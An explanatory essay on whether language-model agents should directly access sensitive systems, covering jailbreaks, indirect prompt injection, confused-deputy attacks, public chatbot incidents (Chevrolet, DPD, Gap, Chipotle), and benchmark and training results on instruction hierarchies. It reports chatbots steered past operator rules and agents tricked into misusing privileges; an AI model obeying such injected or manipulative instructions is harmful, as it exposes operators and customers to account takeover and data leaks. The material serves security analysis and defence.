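# Should language-model agents have direct access to sensitive systems? The argument from jailbroken and off-topic chatbots

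## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Many companies answer customers with chatbots that run on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Some of these chatbots only answer questions, while others can also act, for instance by filing a return or changing account details. Users regularly get both kinds to ignore the instructions of the companies that run them. Some security researchers and government agencies have concluded from this that a language model should never have direct access to a system whose misuse would do serious harm.

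An online retailer that runs a support chatbot, for example, is the chatbot's operator. It writes a page of instructions, called the system prompt, telling the model to be polite, discuss only orders, and change the email address on an account only for its owner. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that such prompts describe, in ordinary language, what the model is for in a particular application. The software places the system prompt before the conversation in the text that the model reads. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the software adds the question to this text, and the model continues it with a reply.

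The model cannot open the retailer's database itself, so to find the parcel it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies details such as an order number. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. These steps may repeat several times before the customer sees an answer. A language model with such tools is an agent, because its output can cause actions as well as text.

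Suppose the retailer's agent has two tools, one that looks up orders and one that changes the email address on an account. Password-reset links go to that address, so whoever controls it can usually take over the account and any payment card stored there.

### Steering, jailbreaks and injected instructions

Off-topic steering means getting a chatbot to do harmless work outside the task its operator set, such as when a customer gets a retailer's chatbot to help with algebra homework. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), a paper on training chatbots to keep to their subject, gives an equally mild example, in which a user who has just booked a flight asks the booking assistant how to get a pilot's license. The user steers the chatbot through the ordinary chat window, and any harm falls on the operator, who pays for the computing. A law professor discussing possible claims for breach of a chatbot's terms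 of use told Gizmodo in June 2026 that this harm is hard to quantify. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) adds damage to the operator's reputation. It describes a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets a company's chatbot to write something off-topic, funny or disparaging about the company, and the result makes the news.

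A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its training or its operator forbids. Like off-topic steering, it comes from the user through the chat window, but it can harm people outside the conversation. If a customer gets the retailer's agent to change the email address on a stranger's account, the stranger loses the account. The boundary between jailbreaks and off-topic steering is not sharp, since getting the agent to do algebra homework also breaks one of the retailer's rules. The difference is whether the forbidden act is itself harmful. This matters because a chatbot's willingness to do algebra does not show that it would hand over an account.

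In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads for someone else, such as an email or a web page, and doesn't need to open the chat. If the retailer let its agent consult product reviews, an attacker could hide instructions in a review and wait for another customer to ask about the product. NIST distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect injections by what the attacker controls. In a jailbreak, the attacker controls the queries to the model, while in an indirect injection the attacker controls a resource that the model will take in later. NIST adds that the victim of an indirect injection is often the model's own user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a mixed case in which an attacker tricks a customer into entering a malicious prompt, which gets the chatbot to look up the customer's data and leak it.

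Definitions of these terms vary in the literature. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", reserves it for attacks on applications that combine a developer's trusted text with untrusted text from elsewhere. Willison (2024) defines jailbreaking as defeating the safety filters inside the model itself. By these definitions, the customer who gets the retailer's agent to disregard its system prompt has carried out a prompt injection, not a jailbreak. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy, Willison complained that the agency had wrongly classified jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both under "direct prompting attacks". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call both direct and indirect attacks prompt injections.

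### Privilege and the confused deputy

Privilege is what a program can technically read or change, regardless of its instructions. The retailer's rule that only an account's owner may change the address is a sentence in the system prompt, so it doesn't reduce the agent's privilege. If the address tool accepts any account number, the agent has the privilege to change every customer's address.

A sensitive system is one whose misuse would cause serious or irreversible harm. Examples include account credentials, payments, private records and production databases (the live data a business runs on). The retailer's address tool also qualifies because of the reset links.

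The standard advice about privilege is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle, called least privilege, in their 1975 survey *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the case for it does not depend on there being an attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies the principle to agents. One of its everyday examples of a violation is a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

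Excess privilege is particularly dangerous in a program that takes requests from people with less privilege. The programmer Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from the timesharing company Tymshare. Customers there ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy points out that the code that wrote the output had been correct until the staff added the permission. It became wrong then because the compiler now had authority from both the user and the company, and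 no way to keep the two separate.

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority for a person who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe such an agent, which installs security patches and can write anywhere on a company's devices. An insider with no administrative rights asks it, in one request, to apply a patch and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

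Hardy's solution was to have each user give the compiler a token that both identified the output file and carried the user's own authority to write to it. The compiler would then not have needed to use the company's authority on a user's file. Whether language models can be fixed in a similar way is disputed. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers can fix the classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable".

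### Direct and mediated access

How much "never" forbids depends on what "direct" means. Access is direct if the model's output takes effect with no independent check on whether the action is allowed. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent to change an email address, and the model writes a tool call with an account number and the new address. With direct access, the software runs the call, and the only safeguard against an unauthorized change is the model's own reading of its instructions.

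Under mediated access, ordinary software outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks every action against fixed rules before it takes effect. The retailer's monitor might require that the account number in the call match the account the customer has logged in to, and that the customer type back a code sent to the old address. The monitor takes no input from the conversation, so a call for somebody else's account fails even if the customer has completely fooled the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose much the same for a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. Either the customer supplies credentials when the model tries to act, or the software bars the model from all other customers' data for the session.

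The word "every" in that definition matters. Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement complete mediation, and they were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The Australian guidance illustrates the risk with a support agent similar to the retailer's. The company grants the agent broad access at start-up and does not check again. An attacker who compromises a scheduling add-on can then use the agent's old approvals to reach account-management functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

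Advocates of mediation acknowledge that it cannot prevent every error. *AC4A* (2026) presents an access-control system that treats the agent as untrusted and confines it to the permissions a user has granted, but the system cannot ensure that an action within those permissions is correct. If the retailer's agent misspells the new address of a customer who has properly logged in, a monitor that checks only identity will let the error through.

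Some common arrangements fit neither description. A company may have a person approve each action, or it may use a guard, meaning a learned classifier or second model that screens what the agent reads or tries to do. Both are checks, but neither applies fixed rules. An attacker may be able to fool the guard along with the agent.

"Never" can therefore mean two things. On the strict reading, no language model should have access to a sensitive system, and the retailer would have to remove the agent's address tool. On the weaker reading, the agent may keep the tool as long as a reference monitor checks its requests. Official advice contains elements of both. The Australian guidance tells organizations never to grant agents "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", which allows narrow and restricted access. But its next sentence tells them to use agents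 only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out most access to sensitive systems.

### The argument in five steps

With the weaker reading in its conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Users can steer chatbots past their operators' instructions.
2. This follows from how language models work, so nobody can rely on its disappearing.
3. A steered agent can do whatever its privileges allow.
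4. Some systems cannot tolerate that.
5. So no language model should have direct access to those systems.

The security writer Bruce Schneier gave an early version of the first two steps in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). He went from a car dealership's chatbot that someone had tricked to a general weakness, the mixing of data with commands, which he traced back to the telephone network. The British post of 2025 covers nearly the whole argument. More recent papers tend to assume the opening steps and start from the conclusion. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) has the shortest formulation: "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism".

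Each step needs its own kind of evidence. A screenshot of a support bot writing code proves that steering is possible, which is all step 1 literally claims. Finding out how often steering works and how much skill it takes requires tests across many chatbots, including attempts by ordinary users. Most of the familiar examples are harmless, but the later steps concern harmful actions, which developers train models to refuse. The argument therefore also needs evidence, beyond what step 1 literally claims, that the same weakness extends to harmful actions.

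The claim in step 2 is about the future, so supporting it requires both an explanation of why models fail and evidence on whether newer ones fail less. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Researchers count it per attempt, within a set number of attempts, or per scenario, and this choice greatly affects the result. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The rate also depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after seeing how the model or its defense responds, is a harder test than a fixed list of known tricks.

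Step 3 is partly true by definition, since a program's privilege is what it is able to do. David C therefore equates the worst case of an injection with giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Only incidents, such as the account takeovers through a support bot at Meta, can show whether real attackers get that far.

Step 4 is about the systems and the people who depend on them, so experiments on models cannot settle it. It depends on how large a loss would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how the agent compares with whatever it replaces. Human support staff also sometimes change addresses for impostors. A retailer that has always tolerated a few such cases a year would need a reason to hold software to a stricter standard. One possible reason is that a trick that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy at once.

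The conclusion needs evidence that mediated access works as its designers intend. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets a demanding test in which an attacker who controls everything the model writes must still be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to the agent. The conclusion also requires that an architecture that passes this test leave the agent useful enough to be worth running, and that simpler measures such as guards and approval prompts be insufficient. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* treats the need for some check on privileged actions as common ground in current guidance, but finds less agreement on where to put the check and how much protection it provides.

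## How well do chatbots keep to the subject they are given?

Much of the public evidence that users can steer company chatbots consists of screenshots. These are easy to fake, and few people post one of a chatbot declining. In the four best-known cases, though, the company or its supplier responded, or journalists investigated further.

### Four public cases

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, noticed that the chat window on a Chevrolet dealer's website ran on ChatGPT. He asked it for a Python program and got one, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). His screenshots spread, and other people tried the chatbot too. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to accept an offer of $1 for a Chevy Tahoe, which had a list price starting at $58,195, as VentureBeat noted.

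The Autopian, a car magazine, tried the chatbots about a day after the first reports. They turned down every question that had nothing to do with cars, so the magazine couldn't confirm that the screenshots were real. But Fullpath (2023), the company that supplied the bot, acknowledged on its website that people had got it to write a poem and a Python script, price a car at a dollar and recommend a Tesla. Fullpath also counted 3,000 attempts to get silly answers and said 99% of them failed. The company had an interest in reporting a high figure, and its statement ends by offering a free trial. Business Insider's reporter read some of the logs, though, and confirmed that the bot had often refused.

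If the figure is right, about 30 attempts succeeded, and a handful of those were enough to make the news. The $1 offer was not legally binding. Fullpath shut down the bot on that dealer's site, and other affected dealers began disabling theirs. Apart from the loss of the chatbot, the only known harm was some ridicule.

A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery firm DPD, posted screenshots of the firm's chatbot swearing at him and writing a poem about how useless DPD was. The screenshots had more than a million views, according to The Independent's *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*. In a statement carried by Sky News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'*, DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before. It had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat, which it said had worked well for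 years.

SecurityWeek's *Beware* reported that some observers doubted this explanation and thought the output looked like the result of an ordinary jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since an update might have removed a restriction and made the chatbot easier for the customer to jailbreak. As with the Chevrolet dealer, the known damage to DPD was embarrassment and the loss of a feature.

Sierra, a startup valued at $10 billion, supplies chatbots to other companies. The Information reported that it had apologized to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got the chatbot on Gap's website to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra blamed a "bad actor" who had tried to jailbreak more than a dozen of its clients' agents. EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports Sierra's explanation that its detection system had stopped every attempt except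 the one on Gap, where the guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". Sierra corrected the settings, and the bot stayed online.

This account comes from the company with the most to lose. If it is accurate, Sierra's protections worked for nearly all the clients under attack, but a single wrong setting disabled them for Gap.

The Information's reporter also tried two other companies' chatbots, apparently without any trickery. The chatbot at Glean, an AI search company, advised on how much vodka to buy for a party of 20 and answered medical and legal questions about an injured guest. The chatbot at AutoRabit, which sells software for managing code, gave advice on taking psilocybin mushrooms. These results come from the reporter's own tests rather than strangers' screenshots, and they suggest that some company chatbots had hardly any working restrictions on subject.

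The restaurant chain Chipotle has a chatbot called Pepper that takes orders, and in March 2026 developers found that it would also write Python code. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) is based on a LinkedIn post by the head of Docket, a company it recommends for testing chatbots. The article says Chipotle had already fixed the problem.

By June, however, two developers had turned Pepper into a free source of computing. Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat window communicated with the software behind it, so that other programs could use the model too. He called the result "free inference via fast food" (inference means running a trained model). Rob Dezendorf then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and named the combination ChipotlAI Max. He also published a guide to doing the same with the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot,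 Sephora and Expedia. Chipotle quickly changed its software to cut off the connection. It had not sued at the time of Gizmodo's report.

CX Foundation thought Chipotle had risked spending significant sums on computing, but Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect the company's costs. Neither gave a figure. A few coding questions typed into a chat window cost little, but a coding tool can cost more because it can send long requests all day. CX Foundation also reported that people were using Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, for free computing, citing a post on X and an example from an industry analyst.

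Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, had two weaknesses. The model answered coding questions, and Chipotle's servers accepted requests from programs other than its own chat window. Only the first is evidence about language models. The second was an ordinary software flaw that Chipotle could fix without making the model any better at following instructions.

### A test of 20 open models and six closed ones

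Apart from Fullpath's count, these cases don't show how often chatbots stray. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured this by giving language models a fixed job and asking them questions outside it. They wrote 21 system prompts for roles such as a bank's helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt described the role, listed what the chatbot should and should not handle, and included rules for resisting injections, a stock reply for questions outside the job, and examples of good answers and refusals. Lei and colleagues call these chatbots agents, but they tested only which questions the chatbots answer, not what they do with tools.

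Each chatbot received three kinds of questions:

- **Legitimate questions.** GPT-5 wrote 50 for each role, and three people checked that they belonged to it.
- **Plain off-topic questions.** These were 3,351 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to international law.
- **Disguised off-topic questions.** A language model rewrote the same exam questions to look like the chatbot's normal business. A second model compared the versions and judged that about 99% still asked the same thing.

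Lei and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi for the open-weight models, which anyone can download. That made more than 220,000 questions per model.

A refusal counts as correct if the question is off-topic, whether it is asked plainly or in disguise, and as an error if the question is legitimate. The chatbot gets no credit for answering an exam question correctly, since it should have refused.

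The overall score is the harmonic mean of *A*, the share of legitimate questions that the chatbot accepts, and *R*, the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions. This mean, 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), is lower than the ordinary average whenever the two differ. A chatbot that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero. Meta's Llama-3.3, for example, accepted 99.6% of legitimate questions but refused only 69.7% of the plain off-topic ones and 4.2% of the disguised ones, so its *R* was about 37 and its score was 54.

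The table gives the English results for the larger open model from each family and for all six closed models, in percent.

| Model | Accepts legitimate | Refuses plain off-topic | Refuses disguised off-topic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| Mistral (24B) | 73 | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99 | 80 | 36 | 73 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95 | 84 | 28 | 70 |
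| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74 | 94 | 18 | 64 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |
| **Closed** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97 | 99 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 98 | 93 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 8 | 78 | 60 |

Most of the open models in the table could recognize an exam question as off-topic unless it was disguised. The smaller open models generally did worse, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 scored only 24. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 97, which is hard to reconcile with Lei and colleagues' conclusion that all the models they evaluated "remain highly operationally unsafe". They argue more convincingly that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for operational safety. When they disguised one coding request further, both GPT-5 and a Claude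 Opus model answered it, even though it was outside the assigned role.

These scores are out of date, because the newest models tested are from 2025. Even then, scores depended heavily on which model a company chose, so a low score for an open model from that year is poor evidence about a leading model today.

Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without a mode that makes the model reason at length before answering. In English, five of the seven scored lower with the mode on, and the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 72 to 34. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives the model more opportunity to justify accepting a disguised question. But the 30-billion-parameter version rose from 65 to 89, so this explanation cannot be complete.

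A single lapse also made further lapses more likely. In a test with a human-resources chatbot, Lei and colleagues first asked a disguised question that the model was known to accept, then asked other disguised questions in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions dropped from 69% to 3%, and Mistral's from 93% to 29%. Tests that ask one question at a time can therefore understate how often a model will answer disguised questions from a persistent user.

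### Tighter filters and lost customers

Lei and colleagues tested whether longer instructions keep a chatbot on topic. They divided a system prompt into eight paragraphs and added them one at a time. With the full prompt, Mistral refused 77% of disguised questions, up from 7% with only the first paragraph, but it also accepted fewer legitimate questions, down from 91% to 72%. Llama-3.3 continued to accept nearly all legitimate questions, but it refused at most 5% of the disguised ones at any prompt length.

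They also tested two remedies, P-ground and Q-ground, that automatically add a short text after the customer's message. P-ground tells the model to refocus on its system prompt before responding. Q-ground has the model restate the question in its simplest form and then respond to that.

P-ground raised Llama-3.3's score by 41 points, from 54 to 95, and the model still accepted 98% of legitimate questions. Qwen-3 (30B) gained 27 points. GPT-5 had less room to improve. It gained about three points from either remedy and still answered roughly a quarter of the disguised questions.

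P-ground did more harm than good for some models. Gemma-3's acceptance rate for legitimate questions fell from 74% to 37%, and its score fell by 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate fell from 97% to 57%. Mistral's fell from 67% to 19% in Hindi, so a bank using it would have turned away about four out of five customers with legitimate questions.

The score gives legitimate and off-topic questions equal weight, so it does not show how much this matters to a business. Suppose the retailer's chatbot receives 1,000 questions a day, of which 990 are legitimate and ten are disguised requests for something else. At Flash-Lite's rates, adding P-ground would stop about six more of the disguised requests each day, but it would also refuse about 400 more legitimate questions.

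Many operators would reasonably prefer to give away the six answers. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that ordinary shoppers ask about brake lights and service appointments. Companies may therefore allow off-topic answers partly because they have little to gain from preventing them. However, Olson (2025), in *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, reported that some firms were abandoning chatbots because they feared liability and loss of control.

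### From harmless questions to harmful actions

Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and they treat such answers as a proxy for the failure of its safety guardrails. Their experiment can't establish this, because the off-topic questions were all exam questions, and none asked the chatbot to reveal a customer's records or issue a refund. To show that off-topic answers predict guardrail failures, they would have had to test the same models for both.

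Chatbots probably refuse harmful requests more reliably than off-topic ones. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests whatever job an operator has given them. They do not train them to refuse algebra, and a model that helps with homework is doing what its developer normally wants. Only the operator's instruction rules it out. The same model might therefore write a Python script for a customer ordering a burrito and still refuse to write malware.

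The Chevrolet case weakly supports this view. Fullpath counted hundreds of attempts to hack the chat, separate from the attempts to get silly answers, and said that all of them failed. Horwitz added that the bot never disclosed confidential dealership data. But neither statement shows that the bot had any such data to disclose. A penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their systems) wrote in TechTarget that he had not seen the $1 car offer as a significant threat, since the dealer would not honor it. He has since changed his mind about the danger of such manipulation.

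The inference is stronger for actions that look harmless. A request to change the email address on an account reads much the same whether it comes from the owner or an impostor. The impostor's request is harmful because of who sends it, and training a model to refuse requests for malware or weapons does little to help it identify the sender. If the retailer relies on its system prompt to stop impostors, the rule protecting its customers' accounts is the same kind of safeguard as the rule against algebra.

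In 2023 the security company Immersive Labs invited the public to extract a secret from a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, and more than 34,500 people took part, SecurityWeek reported. When the only protection was an instruction not to reveal the secret, 88% succeeded. Immersive Labs added further instructions and then software that screened for leaks, and at the tenth and hardest level 17% still succeeded. The model is long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the secret was an arbitrary word, which a model has no reason to protect except that the operator told it to, and discount codes and internal notes may seem just as harmless to reveal.

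An agent that can take harmful actions also needs a much lower failure rate. By Fullpath's count, the Chevrolet bot resisted 99% of the attempts to get silly answers, which is good enough when the worst result is a poem or an unenforceable offer. If the retailer's agent resisted impostors equally well, about 30 customers would still lose their accounts after 3,000 attempts.

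## Why can written instructions not bind a language model?

The retailer could respond to those 30 lost accounts by making its system prompt stricter and adding a warning about impostors. Clearer wording helps, sometimes a great deal, but it cannot give the certainty of a database permission, because of how a language model processes its instructions.

### One request, one sequence of tokens

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent whether a kettle is noisy, and the agent calls a tool that fetches product reviews. The model now has the retailer's system prompt, the customer's question, and reviews by strangers. The retailer wants the model to obey the system prompt, answer the question within that prompt's limits, and treat the reviews only as information.

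The software joins the three into one text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The word "refund" has the same embedding in the system prompt as in a review. The model then passes these numbers through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates the numbers at one position by mixing in numbers from the positions before it. At the position where the next token is due, the update is a weighted sum:

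Σ(system prompt) *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σ(question) *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σ(reviews) *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is the information from token *j*, and *a*ⱼ is the weight the model gives it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) splits the sum into trusted and untrusted parts in much the same way, to show that untrusted text enters the same calculation as the operator's rules. Giving the reviews zero weight would keep them out of the sum, but then the model could not use them to answer the question.

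The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model generates a tool call the same way it generates any other text, without checking the call against a stored list of permissions.

David C sums this up by saying that a model only ever has "next token", with no distinction between data and instructions. This is right about the input, but models do learn to tell the parts of a prompt apart. Pant and colleagues compared a small Llama model's internal states when it processed system prompts and users' messages. The states differed most around the eighth layer and less towards the output, and they overlapped in every layer measured. (Some of the difference may come from subject matter, since system prompts and chat messages are about different things.) The model has therefore learned some distinction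 between instructions and data, but nothing forces its output to follow that distinction.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers found a reliable cure. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose the retailer's website looks up orders by surname, and a careless programmer has it paste whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks:

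```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

This works until somebody named O'Brien visits:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The database takes the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name, reads the rest as part of the command, and reports an error. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types valid SQL after the apostrophe to get the database to run it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organizations breached this way in the 2010s.

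The cure is a parameterised query, in which the programmer leaves a blank for the name:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends this command first, and the database works out its structure. The program then sends the name separately, and the database compares it with the surnames on file. Because the command's structure is already fixed, no characters in the name can change it.

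A prompt has no equivalent of the blank. The retailer could write "Answer this customer's question" and put the question in a labeled field, but the model would work out what to do from both together, rather than turning the instruction into a fixed operation and then applying it to the question. It has to, because the right response depends on what the customer means. David C notes that marking external content with labels such as XML tags can make injection harder. But unlike a database, which follows a grammar that its programmers wrote, a model responds to a label according to its training.

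David C's conclusion is more cautious than some retellings of it. David C writes that it is "very possible" that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and later that there is "a good chance" of this. The post's strongest claim, that the risk can't be mitigated, is qualified by "I'd argue". The post offers an explanation and a forecast, and doesn't claim to prove that a cure is impossible.

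The history of SQL injection is also a warning that safer practices can take years to spread, even when a flaw has a known cure. By David C's account, attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became normal.

### Teaching a model whom to obey

Developers try to make up for the missing separation by training the model to give text different priority depending on whether it comes from the operator, the user or a tool. The software marks the source of each piece of text with special tokens. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed such training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), where they compared existing models to a computer that runs every instruction in "kernel mode", with full control of the machine.

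The markers can be forged because they are also tokens in the same sequence. Pant and colleagues point out that if an attacker gets a marker into untrusted text, it has exactly the same embedding as a genuine one. Software can strip markers from whatever users and websites supply, but it must also label every piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that labeling mistakes are serious because the model's training gives more influence to text with a privileged label.

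OpenAI currently gives priority to its own system message, then to the operator's instructions (which it calls the developer message), then to the user, then to the output of tools. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines following this order as a process of elimination. The process starts with all possible responses and goes down the list of roles, each time keeping only the responses that satisfy that role's instructions. If no response would be left, it skips that role's instructions and moves on.

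If the retailer's system prompt forbids changing a stranger's address and an impostor asks for that, no response can satisfy both, so the model is supposed to follow the system prompt and ignore the request. Software that reliably applied this rule to every tool call would be a reference monitor. But no part of the model applies the rule, and training only makes responses that agree with it more likely.

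Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini by having another model attack it. The attacker wrote a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking rule, tested it, and revised it several times. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had kept the rule, and training rewarded it when it had. The rules were simple enough for a program to check, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word.

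Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the improvement extended to kinds of conflict not in the training. The trained model did slightly worse than the original in a comparison of ordinary chat answers. Guo and colleagues then paid people to attack both models, with a bounty for success. The attackers, who could keep revising their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one.

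That is a large improvement, but a trained preference still doesn't protect a system in the way a permission does. If the retailer removes the agent's permission to write to the accounts table, every attempt the agent makes to change an address fails, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the settings. Engineers can't confirm a trained preference by reading the model's weights, so they can only test it on examples and estimate how often it fails on others.

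### How often models keep to the order

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 language model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asked for something the system prompt prohibited. In others, an instruction hidden in a tool's output conflicted with what the user wanted. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The table gives the average and the results for three individual models, in percent.

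| What the model had to respect | Average of 32 | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 3 (235B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's limits on topic and stance | 94 | 98 | 98 | 73 |
| Operator's limits on which tools to use | 71 | 100 | 82 | 41 |
| Operator's limits on a tool's targets and settings | 92 | 100 | 96 | 75 |
| User's task, against instructions in tool output | 70 | 97 | 100 | 5 |

In these tests, the models kept to their subject fairly well on average. That is better than the previous section's results might suggest, partly because the off-topic questions there were disguised. The models were much less reliable about which tools they could use, so how well a chatbot stays on topic is a poor guide to how well it follows other rules. They did worst with a rule against calling any tool, which they followed only 53.2% of the time. An operator can ensure that a chatbot calls no tools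 by not connecting any.

The retailer's rule about addresses limits a tool's target, because it restricts whose account the agent may change. Average compliance with such limits was 91.5%, and GPT 5.4 scored 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100% against instructions in tool output. These scores are impressive, and developers have since released newer models. But McCauley and colleagues generated their conflicts from fixed templates, and each test had only one user message, so nobody revised a failed attack and tried again.

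The wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average compliance with system prompts rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the score dropped to 85.0%, though it then counted a correct refusal in the wrong words as a failure. Earlier research was less encouraging. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, IHEval, in which stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little, and a study called Control Illusion, which found that models responded more to social signs of authority than to the official ranking of roles.

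### What the impossibility results prove

Several papers claim to prove that models, or the filters around them, will always be open to attack, but each proves something narrower than its title or abstract suggests.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

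P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved generator, and α is its share of the mixture before any prompt. Training can make α tiny, but a prompt containing text that P₋ is more likely to produce than P₊ raises the odds of P₋. If P₋ and P₊ differ by at least β on average in every new sentence, measured on a logarithmic scale, each sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies those odds by about e^β.

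For example, let α be one in 66 million, which is about e^−18, and let β be 5. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about 148, and after four sentences the badly behaved generator is ahead by about seven to one. Both values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Their first theorem says that some prompt of length

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

brings the model's behavior to within ε of the badly behaved generator's level. Length here means the number of sentences. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad behavior a thousand times rarer adds only about 7/β sentences to the attack.

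A second theorem shows that, under further assumptions about how similar the two generators are, a protective system prompt only increases the length of attack that is sufficient, roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. When Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, a protective prompt delayed the change in behavior by about one sentence.

The theorems depend on P₋ staying bad whatever the prompt contains, and on the two generators staying distinguishable however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two generators from a real model, so they used a specially trained copy in place of P₋. They found that the real model's behavior changed much as the theory predicted. This supports the theory for Llama 2, which is now old, and for the traits they tested, such as agreeableness.

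The framework also fits the retailer's problem badly. It scores each sentence by itself as good or bad, but whether a change of address is harmful depends on who asks. Wolf and colleagues' theorem would not apply if training removed a behavior completely, but the retailer can't remove address changes because its agent has to make them for genuine customers.

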